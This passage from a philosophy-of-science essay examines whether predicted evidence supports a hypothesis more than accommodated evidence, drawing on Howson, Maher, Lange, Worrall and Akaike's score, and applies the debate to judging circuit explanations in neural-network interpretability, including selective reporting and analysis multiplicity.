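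Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, also derived that a fitted hypothesis ends up exactly as probable as its framework was at the start. This is false in the table, where the framework started at 1/2 and the fitted setting ends at 1/9. The derivation assumes that the observed result is as probable given the adjustable framework as it is overall, but in the table these probabilities are 1/8 and 9/16.

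The condition can hold when there are more rivals. Suppose the two frameworks start at 1/16 each, and other accounts share the remaining 7/8 and together give the result a 1/16 chance. The overall probability of the result is then 1/8. Observing it raises the rigid framework to 1/2 and the fitted setting to 1/16, which is the probability its whole framework had at the start. The odds between them are still 8 to 1. We have learned which setting to use but nothing about whether the adjustable framework is right. Explanations of networks often have many rivals, so this example may be closer to a reviewer's situation.

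For a circuit, the adjustable part might be a distance. In Ines's account, the first head tags each word with the word before it, so the second head can only copy the word directly after an earlier appearance of the current word. In a rival account, the second head finds the earlier appearance some other way and copies the word a fixed distance after it, and that distance is equally likely to be anything from one word to eight. In testing, the model copies the very next word. If the reviewer thought the two accounts equally probable beforehand, she should now favor Ines's by 8 to 1.

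She doesn't need to know who proposed what. If Ines had guessed "a distance of one word" in advance and Omar had arrived at the tagging account after seeing the random strings, the odds would still be 8 to 1 in favor of Omar's account. When two researchers hold the same hypothesis, as Ines and Omar did originally, the calculation favors neither of them.

The odds depend on the reviewer's starting probabilities. If she had reason to think that training favors short distances, and gave half of the adjustable account's probability to a distance of one, the odds would fall to 2 to 1. If she had searched for a head that attends to the preceding word and found none, she might consider the tagging account much less probable than its rival from the start. If she gave it a twentieth of the rival's probability, and treated the eight distances as equally likely again, the adjustable account would win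 by 5 to 2. Howson accepted that a hypothesis gains an advantage by predicting a result but can still lose if it was implausible enough to begin with.

### Whether fitted evidence counts for nothing

Giere defended the opposite extreme, that evidence gives no support to a hypothesis built to fit it. Dellsén calls this view naive predictivism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it the null support thesis. Giere's main example is the physicist Augustin Fresnel, who entered a wave theory of diffraction (the spreading of light around obstacles) for a French Academy of Sciences prize in 1818. Fresnel knew the pattern that light makes behind a straight edge and would not consider any model that failed to produce it. Siméon Poisson, a judge who favored the rival particle theory, then worked out that Fresnel's model implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a circular disk, which nobody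 involved seems to have expected. François Arago ran the experiment and found the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

According to Giere, the straight-edge pattern could not be part of a good test, because any model Fresnel put forward was practically certain to fit it, even if the model was wrong. The spot had played no part in his choice of model, so a wrong model would probably have failed to predict it. Giere mentions a claim that someone had seen the spot a century earlier, and he thinks that observation would have tested the model just as well, provided Fresnel had never heard of it.

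Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment, which can have several outcomes, with the one outcome that occurred. If the model had continued random strings with nonsense, that would have counted against the two-head hypothesis, even though Omar would then have proposed something else. Giere would not accept this reply, because he rejects its premise that support depends only on probabilities relating evidence to hypotheses. He cares about the probabilities of the whole process by which people select and test a hypothesis. A reviewer would like to know how often Omar's way of working produces false explanations that fit, and Giere is right that she learns little about that from one more fit, but the evidence can still support a hypothesis that came from a poor process.

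Howson also had a counterexample to the null support thesis. Suppose someone takes all the balls out of an urn, counts the black and white ones, and proposes the counted proportion of white balls as the hypothesis. This hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and the data prove it. In an earlier version, someone draws tickets from an urn many times, replacing each one, and estimates the proportion of black tickets from the draws. The data support this estimate very well, given that the draws are random, but don't prove it. Deborah Mayo's reply to Giere explains that such examples work because a procedure can guarantee a fit to any data without guaranteeing a fit to a false hypothesis.

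A researcher can do the equivalent of emptying the urn with GPT-2 small by ablating each attention head in turn on a fixed list of prompts and reporting which ablation most lowered the correct answer's score. The results fully establish her claim, even though they also suggested it. They don't establish that the head with the largest effect looks up the previous appearance of a word, because that claim is about how the head works and what it would do on other prompts. The urn example therefore refutes the null support thesis as a general rule, but it doesn't show that most fitted circuits are well supported.

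The thesis may have seemed plausible because, in the table above, the result lowered the probability of the adjustable framework from 1/2 to 1/9 while raising that of its fitting setting from 1/16 to 1/9. Howson accused his colleague John Worrall of confusing the framework with the setting. In 1978 Worrall had argued that results used to construct a theory cannot support it, partly because nobody takes Mercury's orbit as support for Newton's theory. Howson agreed that the orbit doesn't support Newton's theory in general, but he denied that it therefore fails to support the versions that fit it by assuming a flattened sun or a suitable dust cloud. Worrall's later position is closer to Howson's in one respect, since he explicitly denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order in which theory and evidence appear affects the degree of support.

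### Evidence that everyone already knows

Bayes' theorem seems to make the order of hypothesis and evidence matter. On the usual definition, E supports H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). But once we are certain of E, its probability is 1, and P(H | E) equals P(H). Known evidence could then never support any hypothesis. Omar's random strings would give his hypothesis no support because he knew about them first, even though the same strings would support Ines's. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence.

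Howson's solution was to calculate support using the probabilities we would have if we did not know E. The table already does this, because its starting probabilities of 1/2 are those of someone who disregards the result, even if the result is ten years old. Under this method, the strings support the two-head hypothesis equally for both researchers.

The repair requires us to work out what we would believe without E, which isn't always clear. A reviewer may have known for years that language models continue repeated random strings, and much of what she knows about attention heads may come only from research on that behavior. She can easily set aside the result itself, but deciding how much of the rest to set aside takes judgment. Philosophers have proposed many other solutions and still disagree about which is best.

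### Known data and the temptation to cheat

Dellsén argues that accommodation even has an advantage over prediction. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data match it, while one who is still looking for a hypothesis has none yet for the data to favor and can change her hypothesis rather than the data. We should therefore be somewhat more confident that data are accurate when they were accommodated than when they were predicted.

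His examples include both fraud and self-deception, and in each case people made the data fit a hypothesis they already had. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön invented the results of semiconductor experiments, and his colleagues found out because he had used identical random noise in different datasets. Andrew Wakefield reported that eight of twelve children had shown symptoms of autism within days of a vaccination, when only one had. René Blondlot probably believed in the "N-rays" he announced in 1903, and it seems that at least some of the more than forty French scientists who reported seeing them did too.

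Dellsén represents uncertainty about the data with a rule from Richard Jeffrey. The new probability of H is an average of its probability if the data are accurate and its probability if they aren't, weighted by how much we trust the data. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If we are 99% sure of accommodated data and 90% sure of predicted data, H gets 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 from the accommodated data and 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74 from the predicted data. Dellsén isolates this advantage of accommodation by assuming that prediction has no benefits of its own here. He thinks it often does, so the two advantages can offset each other.

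Much of the advantage disappears when a network's weights are public. If Ines publishes her prompts and code, the reviewer can rerun the experiment and become practically certain of the output, whoever predicted it. A rerun would also quickly expose an invented result like one of Schön's. The argument still applies to a company's report about a model that only its staff can run, because a company that has publicly predicted that its model will behave safely has an obvious motive to report results that confirm the prediction.

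Rerunning an experiment also fails to detect some of what Dellsén counts as manipulation, such as leaving out measurements that don't fit. If Ines published only the prompts that fit her explanation, a rerun will reproduce her selection, and the reviewer would have to write new prompts to notice it. Likewise, if she tried several ablation methods and reported only the one that supported her explanation, the reviewer would have to try others. Some interpretability results also depend on a person's judgment that a neuron responds to, say, legal language. A rerun will reproduce the neuron's activations, but someone who hopes to see legal language in them may see it again, much as Blondlot's colleagues saw his rays.

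Omar faces temptation in this setting too. Dellsén's scientist has no hypothesis until the data are in, but a researcher searching for a circuit usually forms one after the first few prompts and then runs hundreds more. From then on Omar has a hypothesis to protect, so Dellsén's advantage applies only to the results he collected before he formed it.

### Whether scientists gave predictions extra credit

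Both sides have looked to history for support. During a 1919 eclipse, astronomers measured starlight bending as it passed the sun, as general relativity had predicted. Syrjänen recounts that the *New York Times* asked J. J. Thomson, president of the Royal Society, to explain the result. Thomson said that nobody could put Einstein's theory into words ordinary people would understand, but that they could easily understand that Einstein had predicted the bending and the eclipse had confirmed it. This is close to what Mill had complained about.

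The historian Stephen Brush studied how scientists assessed general relativity and concluded that they did not give light bending extra weight for having been predicted before it was observed. He reached similar conclusions about theories of electrically charged gas in space and the revival of the big bang theory, but not about the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged 62 elements so that their properties recurred in a pattern, and he described three undiscovered elements that would fill gaps in it. Chemists had found all three, gallium, scandium and germanium, by 1886. Brush argued that the novelty of these predictions helped to persuade chemists. Eric Scerri and Worrall examined the historical record in detail and denied that novelty had played an important part.

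Maher sided with the predictivists on this case. Chemists had been skeptical of Mendeleev, but after the discovery of gallium they became much more confident in his other two predictions. Maher argued that going from 62 elements to 63 could not explain this change, so the chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had *predicted* the 63rd.

But the number of elements is a poor measure of the evidence. Mendeleev had arranged the table around the known elements, whereas gallium had to match a detailed description that the arrangement already implied. Howson and his co-author Allan Franklin argued that this match was improbable unless the periodic law was true, since nobody had an alternative explanation at the time. They argued that this would hold no matter when Mendeleev learned of gallium. Hudson disputed their analysis, prompting Howson's 2007 reply. On their view, gallium deserved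 the weight chemists gave it because of its properties and how few theories could account for them. The chemists' change of mind is compatible with both this explanation and Maher's.

Douglas and Magnus consider the case unresolved. Striking predictions and elegant accommodations often occur together, so it is hard to tell afterwards which persuaded people. Settling the case would also show only what chemists did. If they did give extra credit for novelty, Mill could have replied that chemists, like other people, are too easily impressed by it.

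### What a fully informed judge can ignore

Suppose the reviewer knows exactly what the two-head hypothesis claims. She has a well-founded probability for it that doesn't take the random strings into account, and she knows how probable the strings are under it and under every rival. Learning that the hypothesis came from Ines's notebook then gives her no reason to change her mind, because her probabilities already include anything that Ines's success could have indicated. Strong predictivism implies that she should still give the hypothesis more credit, so the argument refutes that view for a judge in her position.

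Weak predictivism survives this argument because it claims only that prediction is a sign of something else. Even Robin Collins, who titled a 1994 paper "Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction over Accommodation", conceded that when we find out that a theory predicted its data, we can learn something about the theory that gives us an additional reason to believe it.

Unlike the ideal reviewer, an actual reviewer doesn't have a list of every rival to the two-head hypothesis. Her starting probability also depends partly on how good Ines's reasons were, which she may not be able to judge from the notebook. On Keynes's own account, the forecast is then relevant because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it, and a successful forecast is some evidence that the reason was good. Maher's best-known example, in which a person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses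 in a row, is an extreme case of the same inference.

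## What a successful forecast shows about the method behind it

In Maher's example, someone watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, then reads back the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Most of us would give that prediction a probability of about 1/2. A second person writes down 100 results, in no apparent order, before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match the list, and the last result on it is heads. The people Maher talked to gave this prediction a probability close to 1.

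Both people have put forward the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But only the second person's success is evidence of an ability to foresee tosses. Anyone can read back a list, whereas someone guessing would call 99 fair tosses correctly about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts. Even if we had thought that only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses, we should now believe that the second person can.

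On Maher's account, prediction matters because it is evidence about the method, by which he means whatever process generated the hypothesis. He takes a method's reliability to be the probability that a hypothesis it generates is true. A successful prediction makes it more probable that the method is reliable, which makes the hypothesis, including its untested parts, more probable. He proved both steps from Bayesian probability theory and a list of assumptions.

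Maher thought that chemists had reasoned this way about Mendeleev. Looking for patterns among the elements had a poor reputation before 1871. Jöns Jacob Berzelius had warned that corrections to the atomic weights would upset any apparent regularity. When John Newlands presented a "Law of Octaves" to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. The success of Mendeleev's predictions led chemists to take the search for patterns seriously, and in the next century particle physicists judged the same approach a promising way to make sense of their data.

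### Five forecasts from a circuit-finding method

Suppose a lab has a method that takes some behavior of a network and outputs a circuit, and a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the method is reliable. If it is, every forecast the lab derives from its circuits will be right. If it isn't, a forecast with two possible outcomes, such as whether ablating a certain head will change the model's answer, will be right half the time.

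The lab states five such forecasts, and all five come true. With an unreliable method, this would happen with probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(reliable | five correct forecasts) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/32) ≈ 0.78

The next forecast is certain to be right if the method is reliable and has an even chance otherwise, so its probability of being right is 0.78 + 0.22 × 1/2 = 0.89.

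Now suppose the lab gave the method the five results first, and it output a circuit that fits them. It would have done so whether or not it was reliable, so the reviewer's probability that the method is reliable stays at 10%. The next forecast then has a probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/2 = 0.55 of being right. The five results still support the circuit, because they rule out all the circuits that don't fit them, but they don't show whether the method is good at choosing among the circuits that do.

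Howson and Franklin agree with Maher on this much. They rejected his interpretation of the Mendeleev case, but they derived formulas of the same form as his for the coin-toss example.

The size of the advantage depends on the assumptions, though. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Method reliable, after five correct forecasts | Next forecast right, after five correct forecasts | Next forecast right, after five accommodated results |
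|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 89% | 55% |
| A reliable method gives correct forecasts only 90% of the time | 68% | 77% | 54% |
| An unreliable method gives correct forecasts 80% of the time | 25% | 85% | 82% |
| With an unreliable method, the five forecasts are all right or all wrong together | 18% | 59% | 55% |
| The lab ran ten versions of the method and reported only the best | 29% | 65% | 55% |

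Prediction loses the most of its advantage over accommodation when the forecasts are too easy. If ablating a head usually leaves the model's answer unchanged, the lab could be right 80% of the time by always forecasting no change. The next forecast will then probably be right too, but the reviewer could be almost as confident of that after five accommodated results. In Maher's derivation, the advantage of prediction equals the increase in the probability that the method is reliable, multiplied by the chance that the next forecast would be wrong if the method were unreliable. In the original example that is 68 percentage points times 0.5, or 34 points. With easy forecasts it is 15 points times 0.2, or 3 points.

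Overlapping forecasts also provide less evidence. If all five concern the same head on nearly identical prompts, one lucky guess may make them all correct, so the reviewer has effectively seen one success.

The last row assumes that the ten versions are either all reliable or all unreliable. If they are all unreliable, there is still a 27% chance that at least one gets all five forecasts right. Howson gives an extreme example. If enough computers print different sequences of ones and zeros, one of them is certain to match the 99 coin tosses, even though none of them can foresee a toss. *Bayesian “No Miracles Argument” and the priors of truth* applies the same reasoning to the discovery of Neptune. If astronomers had tried ten models of the planet, their chance of predicting its position by luck would have been 0.0003, which is ten times the chance for a single model but still very small.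 Getting five two-way forecasts right by luck is much more likely, so unreported attempts matter much more for them.

Maher's proof also requires the reviewer to be uncertain about the method. If earlier tests had convinced her that it was reliable, or that it was no better than chance, she would learn nothing about it from five more successes, and the two histories would be equally good evidence. Successful forecasts therefore raise confidence in a new interpretability method more than in one whose error rate is well known.

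Another condition is that the choice between forecasting and fitting must not itself indicate whether the forecast will be right. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin in advance and asks for a prediction of all 100 tosses only if the last one was tails. Anyone who is asked to predict and says the last toss will be heads is then sure to be wrong about it, even if the first 99 predictions are right. A lab could cause a milder version of this problem by asking for forecasts only about behaviors where it already expects its method to do well.

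### When anyone could continue the pattern

In 2001 Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In his version the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. One person predicted them all in advance and the other watched them, and both now expect the pattern to continue. We trust their predictions for the hundredth toss equally, or almost equally. Lange concluded that the original example doesn't show a difference between prediction and accommodation as such.

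His diagnosis uses an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An arbitrary conjunction is a statement whose parts are so unrelated that evidence for one doesn't support the others. Syrjänen's example is the claim that gravity bends light and the moon is 385,000 kilometers away. A random-looking list of tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, so 99 correct items don't support the hundredth. If someone predicted all 99, though, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. In the alternating list we can already see the connection, so we don't need a successful prediction to suggest one.

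The altered case is consistent with Maher's proof. Someone with no special insight can continue an alternating pattern and will probably be right about the next toss, so the advantage of prediction nearly vanishes, as it did with easy forecasts. Maher takes the 99 successes as evidence about the caller, while Lange takes them as evidence about the hypothesis.

Lange thought that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions in real science. When optical experiments failed to detect any motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, Hendrik Lorentz supplemented his theory of electrodynamics with the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Evidence for either one did not support the other, and Lange argued that this is essentially why Einstein rejected the combination as ad hoc.

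A circuit hypothesis can have the same fault. Suppose Omar, in the version where he proposes three heads and a neuron, gave each component its role separately to explain a different result. An experiment that confirms one of these roles then gives little evidence for the other three. In Ines's hypothesis, the second head uses the tags that the first one writes, so evidence for the tagging makes it more credible that some later component reads the tags. The reviewer can see this difference from the two hypotheses without knowing how the researchers arrived at them.

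Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Lange's suggestion fails. According to Syrjänen, Worrall's reason is that whether data look arbitrary depends on the theories we have. A table of Mars's positions seems to have no order until one knows Kepler's laws. Syrjänen adds that if scientists can recognize arbitrary conjunctions, they can judge the hypothesis directly and don't need its history. If they can't, Lange still has to explain how its history helps them. Researchers who study networks may well be unable to recognize arbitrary conjunctions, because two attention heads that seem unrelated may communicate in a way that nobody has thought to look for.

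### Aim, fudging and background beliefs

White argues for prediction by asking why a theorist arrived at a theory that entails the data, when so many theories don't. The entailment itself is a matter of logic, so it needs no explanation. If she designed the theory to entail the data, that is a sufficient explanation of why she arrived at it. If she didn't, a good explanation is that her way of choosing theories was reliably aimed at the truth. White compares her to an archer. We can judge an archer's aim by the hits, but not if someone painted the target around the arrow after it landed.

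He claims that some of this advantage survives full information, because even a fully informed observer could not be sure that scientists' principles for assessing evidence are sound, or that their senses and instruments are accurate. When theories that scientists reach by relying on these make successful predictions, she has more reason to trust the process.

One objection is that this credits the method rather than the theory. Syrjänen reports Worrall's example of a theorist who correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row. It seems needless to infer first that the theorist is reliable and then that the theory is true, since the theory led to the predictions. Syrjänen adds that nine successes would support the theory even if the theorist had made shaky assumptions in reaching it. Howson and Franklin objected instead that we cannot meaningfully assign a particular attempt at theorizing a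 chance of success, such as 0.8 rather than 0.6 or 0.2. The 10% in the circuit example is open to the same objection.

White's claim about full information has another weakness, which is that the whole community shares the principles and instruments he mentions. One success therefore supports every theory that depends on them, but it supports each theory only slightly if the principles and instruments already have a long record. Interpretability methods have a much shorter record, so a reviewer who can read every weight in a network may still be unsure whether activation patching identifies what a component normally does. White's argument is therefore stronger for her than for someone judging a theory in an established science.

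Peter Lipton thought the problem with accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a known result, lies in how people do it. A theorist who can't find a natural explanation for an awkward result may settle for a hypothesis that fits poorly with the rest of what we know, as the phlogiston chemists did when they gave phlogiston negative weight. Lipton called this fudging. If scientists could always recognize fudging, they could mark the hypothesis down without asking about its history. But a theorist who has just fudged is badly placed to notice, and may sincerely think her theory is perfectly coherent. Her having known the data when she built the theory is therefore a warning sign. If she made the prediction before seeing the result, she cannot have fudged her theory to fit it.

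Suppose Omar finds that his second head fails to copy the expected word whenever a comma comes before that word. He then adds to his explanation that the head has a secondary role in handling punctuation. This might be true, or he might have added it only to make the explanation fit the failure. After three weeks with this model, Omar will find the addition more natural than a stranger would.

Barnes's account gives more weight to the predictor's reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, someone who publicly endorses a theory before observing one of its consequences must be relying on background beliefs that support the theory. If we consider that person competent, the endorsement is already some evidence that good reasons exist, even if we don't know what they are. A successful prediction confirms those background beliefs, which in turn support the theory. Ines endorsed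 her hypothesis partly because she believed that heads in different layers can pass information to each other. Her success makes that belief more probable, and the belief is relevant to many other circuits.

Syrjänen agrees with the philosopher David Harker's objection that our trust in Ines, rather than her successful prediction, supports her hypothesis. If we trust Omar as much as Ines, and he is just as confident in his hypothesis after accommodating the random strings, we should infer that he also has good reasons we can't see. Barnes can answer that only Ines's reasons have since passed a test. Syrjänen replies that this answer relies on an older argument, that we should be suspicious of people who accommodate until a prediction reassures us. Syrjänen seems right about that, but it doesn't make Barnes's answer wrong. Omar's confidence rests partly on the random strings, so they can't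 also test it independently.

### Which method gets the credit

In the circuit example, "the method" could be a tool, such as activation patching or a program that searches for circuits. It could also be a team whose members know from experience which results to distrust, or a theory that guided the search, such as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The calculation applies to each of these, but the starting probabilities and records of success differ.

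To credit a tool, a reviewer needs to know how everyone else's forecasts with it turned out. Five successes by its inventors are weaker evidence for the tool if ten other teams tried it and gave up. To credit a team, the reviewer needs to know how its other forecasts turned out, including those it made with other tools. Mendeleev's success reflected well on the search for patterns, but earlier chemists had also searched for them, with little success, so some of the credit must belong to his judgment about which patterns to trust. In interpretability, the most direct way to separate the tool's contribution from the team's is to give the same tool to a different team and see whether that team's forecasts are as good.

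A successful forecast supports a theory only to the extent that the forecast depended on that theory. Suppose researchers identify a direction that seems to represent French, and forecast that adding it to the activations will make a model answer English questions in French. A correct forecast would support the linear representation hypothesis for languages. It would give much weaker support to the claim that the network represents deception or uncertainty in the same way, because the forecast could have succeeded even if that claim were false. Ines could have made her forecast without taking any position on the linear representation hypothesis, so her success is only weak evidence for it.

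The reviewer also has to decide how broadly to describe the method. A narrow description, such as "what Ines does with small models", has a short record that is very relevant to her next small model, while a broad one, such as "mechanistic interpretability", has a long record that mixes careful and careless work. The 89% in the example applies to the next forecast of the same sort by the same method. Applying it to a model a thousand times larger requires assuming that the method works equally well there, and five successes on small models give little reason to assume so.

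Ordinary people seem to credit the person who made the prediction. In Strittmatter and colleagues' experiment with the two doctors, 29 of the 101 participants preferred the predicted diagnosis when they explained their probability judgments. Of these, 25 attributed a good quality, such as expertise, to the doctor who had made the prediction. One wrote that this doctor "may be more knowledgeable about the condition". Fourteen mentioned that the prediction had come true, but the researchers could not tell whether they took this as direct evidence of the disease or as evidence of the doctor's skill. Another 13 participants preferred the accommodated diagnosis, mostly because they thought it safer to reason from known results, and some suspected that the predicting doctor would look for confirmation. This is only one experiment about a single successful prediction, but it suggests that people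 who favor predicted evidence reason much as Maher and Barnes do.

### When the reviewer can check the hypothesis herself

All these accounts treat a successful forecast as evidence of something hidden, such as a method, an aim, a fudge or a set of beliefs. A reviewer who can inspect the full hypothesis may not need that evidence.

In the coin case, we are uncertain about the method because it is secret and we see only its output. In their treatment of Mendeleev, Howson and Franklin replaced the secret method with the periodic law, which anyone could read. The formula for the successful coin caller then applies whether the evidence was predicted or fitted afterward, so prediction has no advantage.

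A small circuit is like the periodic law in this respect. The two-head hypothesis takes a couple of sentences to state, and a reviewer with a copy of the model can test each part of it. How the hypothesis was found might affect how much she doubts it at first, but she can soon judge it by her own results. Suppose she gives a circuit that somebody fitted to five results a 10% chance of being correct. She then derives five new two-way forecasts from it, each with an even chance of succeeding if the circuit is wrong, and tests them. If all five succeed, the probability rises to 78%, the same figure as for the method that made its five forecasts in advance.

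She still has to rely on methods that may be unreliable, including her own choice of ablation. If she and Ines use the same flawed tool, her check may repeat Ines's mistake. In that case, Ines's successful forecast still has some value as evidence, especially if it concerned the model's ordinary output, which anyone can observe without the tool.

By contrast, an account of a large model can be too big for the reviewer to hold in her head. Suppose a lab publishes its full explanation of how such a model decides to refuse dangerous requests, which has 4,000 components, each with a label written by a program. The reviewer can read any label, but she can't work out what the explanation implies about a new kind of request without the lab's software and a great deal of computing time. The labels could include a fudge that she never reads.

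She then has to rely on people who understand the explanation better than she does. Magnus (2011), in *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, treats this as normal in science, which develops partly through trust in legitimate experts. She can use the lab's record of forecasts to judge whether that trust is justified, if she can find out what the lab knew when it made them. Barnes observes that scientists don't always report in their papers what they knew and intended when they constructed a theory, so she may have to ask for dated records.

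She could also test 50 labels chosen at random. If those are accurate, she has good reason to trust most of the others, since the same program wrote them. But an explanation can have 4,000 accurate labels and still be wrong about how the components work together to produce a refusal. Testing labels one at a time won't reveal that error. A forecast about a new kind of request might, if the lab can show that the forecast depends on how the components interact and that someone with only the labels would have expected a different result.

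## How much freedom the fitted explanation had

Omar's extra role for punctuation was a single adjustment that a careful reader might notice, but an explanation can also go wrong through many small adjustments that each look reasonable. Most data contain noise, accidental variation that won't recur. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, noise included, but it will then usually predict new points worse than a smoother curve that misses most of the old ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If they are right, a reviewer's concern about Omar's explanation should depend on how much freedom he had to adjust it.

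### Penny, Annie and Akaike's score

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data, and ask whose theory will do better on future data. Penny built her theory on an early portion of the data and then predicted the rest very accurately. Annie had all the data before she proposed her theory, which accommodates all of it.

One way to answer is to compare the theories directly, using a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. A model, in this setting, is a family of curves with adjustable parameters, which are numbers that someone sets by fitting the data. The family of straight lines has two, for slope and height. Akaike's score for a model M is

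score(M) = log P(data | L(M)) − k

where L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the best straight line gives a log-likelihood (the first term) of −20, and the best curve from a family with nine parameters gives −16. The curve fits better, but it scores −25 and the line scores −22, so we should expect the line to predict new data better. Because the logarithm is the natural one, each extra parameter has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including.

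If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if we can calculate the scores of both theories, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if we don't know the theories or how the scientists reached them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and therefore that her theory has the higher score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real scientists are in each situation.

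By this reasoning, when Ines's explanation uses two heads and Omar's uses three heads and a neuron, a reviewer has reason to care how each explanation was reached only if she can't score the two herself.

### Data that fix a free parameter

Worrall treats adjustable parameters differently, dividing a theory into a core claim and more specific claims that settle whatever the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave in an elastic medium, which leaves open the wavelength of each color. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the spacing of the bright and dark bands it forms after passing through two slits. The bands then fit the wave theory with that wavelength, but a different spacing would have given her a different wavelength. Worrall concludes that the bands support this specific version of the theory only if there is independent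 support for the core. He calls this conditional confirmation. Once she has fixed the wavelength, the theory also predicts the pattern the same light will form after passing through a single slit. If that prediction succeeds, it supports both the specific version and the core, without that condition.

Suppose the core of Omar's explanation is that some attention head finds the earlier appearance of the current word. The choice of head is a free parameter. If he chooses the head whose ablation damages copying most, some head will always rank first. The ranking therefore supports "this head does the lookup" only if there is another reason to think a single head does it.

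Like Alai, Worrall asks whether anyone *needed* the data, not whether the theorist used them. Ines didn't need the random strings to arrive at the two-head hypothesis, so the strings support it unconditionally, even when Omar proposes it.

### The adjustable parts of a circuit explanation

A wavelength is one number. A circuit explanation has several kinds of adjustable parts, and most of them are not numbers.

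A researcher chooses the prompts, the metric, the kind of ablation, and a threshold for how much a connection must matter to stay in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that moving their threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three.

Then she has to label the components. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. It could represent "doctor", in which case the model looks biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. Both labels fit all the data, just as "first name" and "unrepeated name" both fitted the Mary-and-John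 prompts when those prompts all had the same form.

Finally, circuits rarely reproduce a network's behavior exactly, so the researcher decides how much error to tolerate. In the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits recovered between 79% and 99% of the full model's accuracy. Apparent accuracy also depends on which connections count as part of the circuit. It rose by up to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected.

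Akaike's score is hard to apply to these choices. It penalizes each adjusted parameter regardless of how many alternatives there were, so choosing one head out of 144 would add no more to the penalty than choosing one out of two. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) also object that the score is undefined for some statistical problems and performs poorly on small samples. They prefer to measure a theory's simplicity by message length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to state the theory and then use it to describe the data. This handles the choice of heads better, since naming one head out of 144 takes about seven bits and naming one out of two takes one bit. With an agreed vocabulary, message length could also include the bits needed to state the labels.

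Neither measure covers the choice of metric or ablation, because these are part of the test rather than the explanation. Two researchers could publish identical circuits, one after a single analysis and the other after fifty, and get the same score.

The noise also differs, because a network normally computes the same activations when given the same input and settings. This leaves little measurement error to fit, but a researcher can instead overfit to her sample of prompts and to quirks of her chosen metric and ablation.

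### Twenty ways to pass

Suppose Omar's explanation is false, and he can test it in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of passing it by luck. The chance that at least one test passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If a researcher reports only the test that passed, readers will think the chance of a coincidental pass was 5% when it was 64%. He may not have intended to mislead anyone. He might have tried one ablation, seen a confusing result, decided that another ablation was more appropriate, and stopped when the results made sense.

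This makes the evidence much weaker. If a true explanation would always pass, passing one test chosen in advance multiplies the odds in its favor by 1/0.05, or 20, while passing at least one of 20 tests multiplies them by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If Omar reports how many tests he tried, readers can correct for the number. For example, they could count a test as passed only if it passes at the 0.25% level, which brings the chance of passing at least one of the 20 by luck back to about 5%.

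Real analyses are seldom independent. Two kinds of ablation applied to the same prompts will often agree, and if all 20 tests always agreed, the chance of a lucky pass would be 5%, the same as for a single test. The 64% is therefore an illustration, and a study's actual chance depends on how often its possible analyses agree.

A forecast removes this freedom only if it also specifies the analysis. If Ines forecasts only that two heads will "matter" for random strings, she can still choose among 20 ways to measure whether they do. This is why preregistration covers measures and pass marks as well as predictions.

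### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the answer depends on such choices, using GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation: seven automated search methods, seven kinds of ablation, four ways of corrupting the prompt, four metrics, three size thresholds, two versions of the prompts, and five random samples of prompts. Excluding duplicate combinations, the plan contained 18,480 analyses.

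One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The failure rate depended heavily on the metric. Almost every analysis found a circuit that met the threshold when the metric was the damage done by removing the circuit, but 78% found none when it was how well the circuit worked alone.

The remaining 7,561 analyses yielded 3,218 different circuits. To compare two circuits, Mahale divided the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4%. Part of this disagreement comes from differences in size. About a third of the analyses gave a circuit with 10 connections, and more than a quarter gave one with 10,000. Even if a 10-connection circuit lay entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their overlap would be only 0.1%.

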